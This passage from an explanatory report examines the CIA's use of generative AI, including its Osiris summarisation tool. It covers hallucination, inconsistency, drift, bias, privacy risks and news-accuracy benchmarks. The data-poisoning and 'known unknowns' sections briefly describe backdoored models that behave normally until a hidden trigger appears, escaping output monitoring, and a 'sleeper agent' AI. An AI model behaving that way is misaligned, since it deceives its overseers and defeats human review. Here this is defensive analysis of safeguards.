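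The type of report is also uncertain. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's blog post, calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's spies. Reports from that directorate usually pass on what a source has said, so producing one would require less judgment than writing an analyst's assessment. But no other account mentions the directorate, and the post is careless with figures, saying that technology reporting doubled and then listing the increase as 200%.

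Later official remarks do not settle the matter. Ratcliffe said in June that "only people can decide which path to follow", and that the agency would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went. Otto reported Ellis's remark in September that AI could cut tasks from hundreds of hours to hours, but did not identify a task.

### The debate in the CIA's journal

Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that generative AI is increasing the pressure for "radical change" in how intelligence agencies work. The paper, published in the CIA's journal in September 2026, describes six forms of what he calls software-defined intelligence, proposes investments and policy changes to bring it about, and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete before they notice.

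Schlickenmaier's warning is older than most of the tools Raman described. He wrote in *Agile Analysis* in 2023 that intelligence analysis was "at risk of obsolescence" and proposed a seven-step process in which analysts would work in teams with data engineers and software developers. His later article is therefore better evidence of one experienced analyst's long-held view than of any recent failure at the CIA, and neither article states agency policy.

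In the companion article *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation by policymakers, who rely on an intelligence service to observe the world and make sense of it for them. An analyst who has a model draft key judgments delegates part of that work again, and the policymaker may not know which part.

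## The limits Raman acknowledges and the safeguards she describes

Raman has acknowledged most of the well-known weaknesses of language models, mainly in her December 2023 interview and at the AWS summit in June 2025. Her main safeguard is a trained officer who reviews the output and is accountable for the decision. The officer can deal with some of these weaknesses far more easily than others.

### False and inconsistent answers

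A language model generates probable text, which can be false. Mulchandani of the CIA warned of this by comparing generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend". He told Bajak in May 2024 that it may spark an original idea, but that he would not yet use it for precise mathematics or to design an aeroplane. Yet he also named summarisation as the CIA's main use of language models, and a summary must report facts such as a death toll correctly.

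Raman's safeguard, as Federal News Network paraphrased it, is to have people evaluate an AI system's inputs and outputs. Osiris's source links make it easier to check the claims in a summary, but not to identify relevant reports the summary omits.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. The software usually picks each word fragment partly at random, weighted by the probabilities the model computes, and one different fragment early on can change the rest of the answer. Raman raised this problem in June 2025 and, according to GovCIO Media & Research, said it was "critically important" that a person judge the result, especially when an AI system is about to act, for example by blocking a network connection.

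A reviewer who sees only one answer cannot tell whether a second run would contradict it. Repeating the question helps, but matching answers are only weak evidence that the answer is correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time, all three of three runs will give it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Engineers can make the software always choose the most probable next fragment of text, which makes answers more uniform but not more accurate.

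Current chatbots seem fairly consistent on simple public questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks and scored their answers to 22 of them. The models answered many questions reliably, and Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases. It more often found chatbots presenting outdated information as current.

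### Drift and poisoned data

Model drift is a decline in a model's performance as real data come to differ from the data it was trained on. A program that sorts reports may learn to recognise missile tests by the names of weapons and officials in one year's reports, then miss some tests when those names change. Raman told Federal News Network that the CIA evaluates its models continuously and trains officers to notice when the quality of the output changes.

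The training is unlikely to help much with sorting. If drift cut the share of important items the sorter finds from 95% to 85% in the earlier triage example, it would miss 75 a day instead of 25. But the analysts' reading list would shrink only from 1,470 items to 1,420, which few people would notice. Continuous evaluation can reveal the decline if people keep labelling fresh samples by hand and comparing the sorter's choices with their own.

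Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a model learns from, to distort its output. An attacker might publish thousands of web pages linking a dissident group to terrorism, then wait for AI developers to gather them as training data. Raman described data poisoning as one of the CIA's biggest concerns. She said the agency was managing supply-chain risks and monitoring both its models' output and the usual connection points between a model and other software.

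Monitoring should catch poisoning that affects many answers, but it is less likely to catch a model that behaves normally until a prompt contains a rare phrase the attacker chose. Osiris runs on commercial models, and the CIA has not said whether it can inspect their training data.

An adversary can also make Osiris produce a false summary without tampering with a model, by planting a false story in the material Osiris collects. Output monitoring may not flag the summary, because the summary matches its source.

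Public chatbots recently did well on a related test. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put the questions to six chatbots and four search engines. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the example of a question that asked why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, but that the AI summaries above search results did worse.

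That week, Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had given its staff misinformation about fake content and false claims, in some cases even after the charity had published articles on them.

The good results may not carry over to Osiris. Its users want to know what foreign governments are telling their own people, so its collection includes propaganda on purpose. A good summary has to report a false claim accurately without presenting it as true, which is harder than rejecting a false premise in a question.

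### Unexplained reasoning and bias

In June 2025 Raman said AI agents were "probably a little bit of a bigger black box". FedScoop took this to refer to the difficulty of explaining why a language model reaches a particular result. The model computes each word from billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason a person could read. If an analyst asks the model to explain an answer, it generates more text, which may sound sensible without describing what produced the answer.

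Raman wanted users to have "a level of explainability", but the reports of her remarks mention no method for providing it. Source links show where a claim came from, but not why the model put it first or ignored a conflicting report. Software can also log every search and database request an AI agent makes. An officer could use the log to reconstruct the agent's actions, but not the reasons for them.

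Bias can enter through the training data or the material collected. If most of a model's training data about a country comes from foreign newspapers, its summaries may reflect those newspapers' view of which events matter. Mulchandani said that models could be "biased and narrowly focused", which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. However, Digital Watch lists countering analytic bias, meaning the analysts' own habits of thought, among the uses of generative AI that Raman described in mid-2024. A model can do this only where its bias differs from the analyst's. If the analyst's knowledge of a country comes from the same newspapers as the model's training data, the model's counter-arguments may not challenge their shared assumptions.

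Raman told TechCrunch that the CIA mitigates bias in its use of AI, according to Global Village Space's summary of the interview. The summary gives no details of how. One simple test for bias would be to give a model two reports identical except for the nationality of the people involved, and see whether it ranks or describes them differently.

### Combining databases, and the shortage of specialists

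Raman said an AI agent might draw on several databases for one task, and that the CIA needed extra checks to make sure this complied with law, policy and data rules. Mulchandani had explained a year earlier that the agency often keeps data separate for legal rather than security reasons.

Combining two sets of data can reveal something that neither contains. In a hypothetical case, one database holds phone locations without names, and another holds property records. Software can identify a phone's user by matching where the phone is each night with the owner of the house there. An officer may have permission to open both databases but not to make that match.

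Access controls can keep an agent out of a database, but it is hard to predict what a permitted combination of data will reveal. Raman did not say whether software or a lawyer would do the extra checks. Mulchandani mentioned emerging technologies that could combine data while keeping encryption and privacy controls in place.

Much of this checking needs specialists, and Raman called the "talent bottleneck" a "huge challenge". Besides training its own staff, the CIA was extending its partnerships with universities, national laboratories and other intelligence agencies. General training can teach analysts to question a summary, but it will not produce many people who can design a test for drift or investigate a poisoned model. The shortage of specialists therefore weakens several of the other safeguards.

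### People who take on the risk

Raman's central claim is that AI augments officers rather than replacing them. "It's really the humans who are taking on the risk," she said in June 2025, adding that people also set the intent and make the decisions. FedScoop then quotes her as saying that a person decides "whether to intervene", but GovCIO has "whether to continue". The difference matters because "intervene" suggests a system that runs until someone stops it, while "continue" suggests one that waits for approval.

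Her claim settles who is responsible for a mistake, but that person may still fail to notice it. Martin points out in the September 2026 article on delegation that policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or observe its missiles firsthand. They therefore cannot easily check what intelligence officers tell them.

An analyst who delegates reading to Osiris is in a better position, because the articles are a click away. But the tool saves time only if the analyst leaves most of them unopened. Suppose an analyst receives 40 summaries in a day, two of which contain a serious error, and checks five at random against their sources. Even an analyst who spots every error in those five has about a 76% chance of missing both faulty summaries (35/40 × 34/39). It makes more sense to check the summaries that look important, such as one about a possible invasion, but this would miss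 a summary that makes an important event look minor.

Better models could make reviewers less careful. People who find no mistakes in a hundred summaries tend to check the next hundred less closely, which psychologists call automation complacency. Most people have less reason than an analyst to be suspicious of AI summaries. BBC research from October 2025 found that just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. There is no public measurement of how many errors CIA analysts catch.

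### How accurately AI systems summarise and cite news

The closest large test of what Osiris does is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 of these broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, put 30 news questions to the free versions of four AI assistants, asking them to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Journalists then checked 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and opinion added by the assistant.

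They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and some problem in 81%. The most common significant problems were with sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

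Many of the errors would matter to an intelligence analyst. ChatGPT attributed a Ukrainian minister's description of a minerals deal to President Zelensky, although the source it cited named the right person. Gemini answered a serious question with material from a satirical radio programme. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, including invented and altered wording.

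Sourcing problems aside, the assistants did worst on subjects where the facts were changing or disputed. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Osiris handles a lot of fast-moving news, so it probably follows the same pattern. An assistant that mixes reports from different days can give a death toll that was never correct, even if every link in its answer is genuine.

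The percentages may not apply to the CIA's tools. The assistants searched the open web, while the Open Source Enterprise chooses what it collects and can keep each item's date and source attached. Gemini's sourcing errors accounted for much of the overall error rate, and the CIA could avoid such errors by building its own links. The models tested are also out of date. ChatGPT, for example, ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

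The BBC's own data already showed signs of improvement. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 answers in a first round, with responses from December 2024, to 37% of 237 in the new one. The improvement may have been greater on a like-for-like basis, because the first round used paid versions of at least three of the assistants and the second used free ones. EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) said the organisers were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round is publicly known.

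The assistants refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full study, which included extra local questions. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of newer models by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, contains 6,000 factual questions in six fields and penalises wrong guesses. The firm also reports how often a model guesses when it fails to give the correct answer, and its fall 2026 tests found large differences between leading models.

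A model can have a low rate and still recall few facts. The lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's standings, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The test also measures recall, whereas a source-linked tool gives the model passages to work from. A model's rate should matter most when Osiris's search finds nothing useful, because a model that tends to guess may then answer from memory. The CIA can choose among suppliers, so it could require that a model answer "I don't know" rather than guess.

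### Americans' data

Purchased data count as open-source material, and data brokers sell a lot of information about Americans. A file of phone locations can show where someone sleeps and which clinic they visit. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, police have generally needed a warrant to demand extended location records from a phone company, but an agency can buy similar data from a broker without going to a judge. A language model adds to the privacy concern because an officer could ask about a person in plain English, without the skill or time such a search once required.

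The CIA's record makes critics less willing to trust it to restrain itself. In a letter made public in February 2022, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich said that the agency had secretly run a bulk collection programme outside the laws that Congress and the public believed governed such collection. The released documents did not show what kind of data the programme collected, and there is no public evidence that any of it went into Osiris. Officials have not said what purchased data Osiris contains.

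When TechCrunch asked Raman about the CIA's secret store of information on US citizens, she said the agency complies with US law and follows ethical guidelines. She has also described working with its general counsel and its privacy and civil liberties office. Lawyers who review a system before launch can stop an unlawful use, but the senators objected that the programme operated without the limits and oversight Congress had written into law. The CIA's claim that it complies with the law could therefore be true without answering their objection.

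The intelligence agencies have relevant rules, including the interim AI guidance of November 2024. A May 2024 framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence calls for extra safeguards on sensitive purchased data, such as large volumes of personal information about Americans, but does not require a warrant. Ewbank's paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) lists broader aims for AI, including respect for human rights, transparency and stronger oversight. Outsiders can read these commitments but cannot see which questions officers ask or which records a system searches to answer them.

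### "Known unknowns" and "smart risks"

Raman was more openly uncertain about future systems. At Vanderbilt in April 2025, she said the CIA was watching for artificial general intelligence, which The Washington Times described as AI that surpasses human abilities. She said it was "still unclear when it's going to hit". Padma Raghavan, a Vanderbilt vice provost, asked whether such AI could act as a "sleeper agent", like a spy who lives quietly in a country for years. Raman answered, "We don't know," and called it "a known unknown".

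The question relates to data poisoning, since a model with a hidden trigger would also behave normally until a certain moment. Raman's main safeguard would be weak against such a model because reviewing its everyday output would reveal little.

She also gave a reason not to wait for certainty. Vanderbilt University quotes her as saying that US adversaries "are moving quickly" on AI. Ratcliffe took this argument further in a prepared speech in June 2026. He compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons" and said the CIA would not "make perfect the enemy of good" but would take "smart risks, experiment, and course correct". *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist".

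An agency that waits for a perfect summariser will leave most of its foreign news unread in the meantime, and its analysts will miss things that an imperfect tool would have found. But Ratcliffe's approach depends on the CIA finding out when it has made a mistake. Users will complain the same day if a new tool crashes, but if it leaves out the only local report of a troop movement, the CIA may not find out until the troops arrive. It will then need the rejected reports and the model's logs to work out what went wrong.
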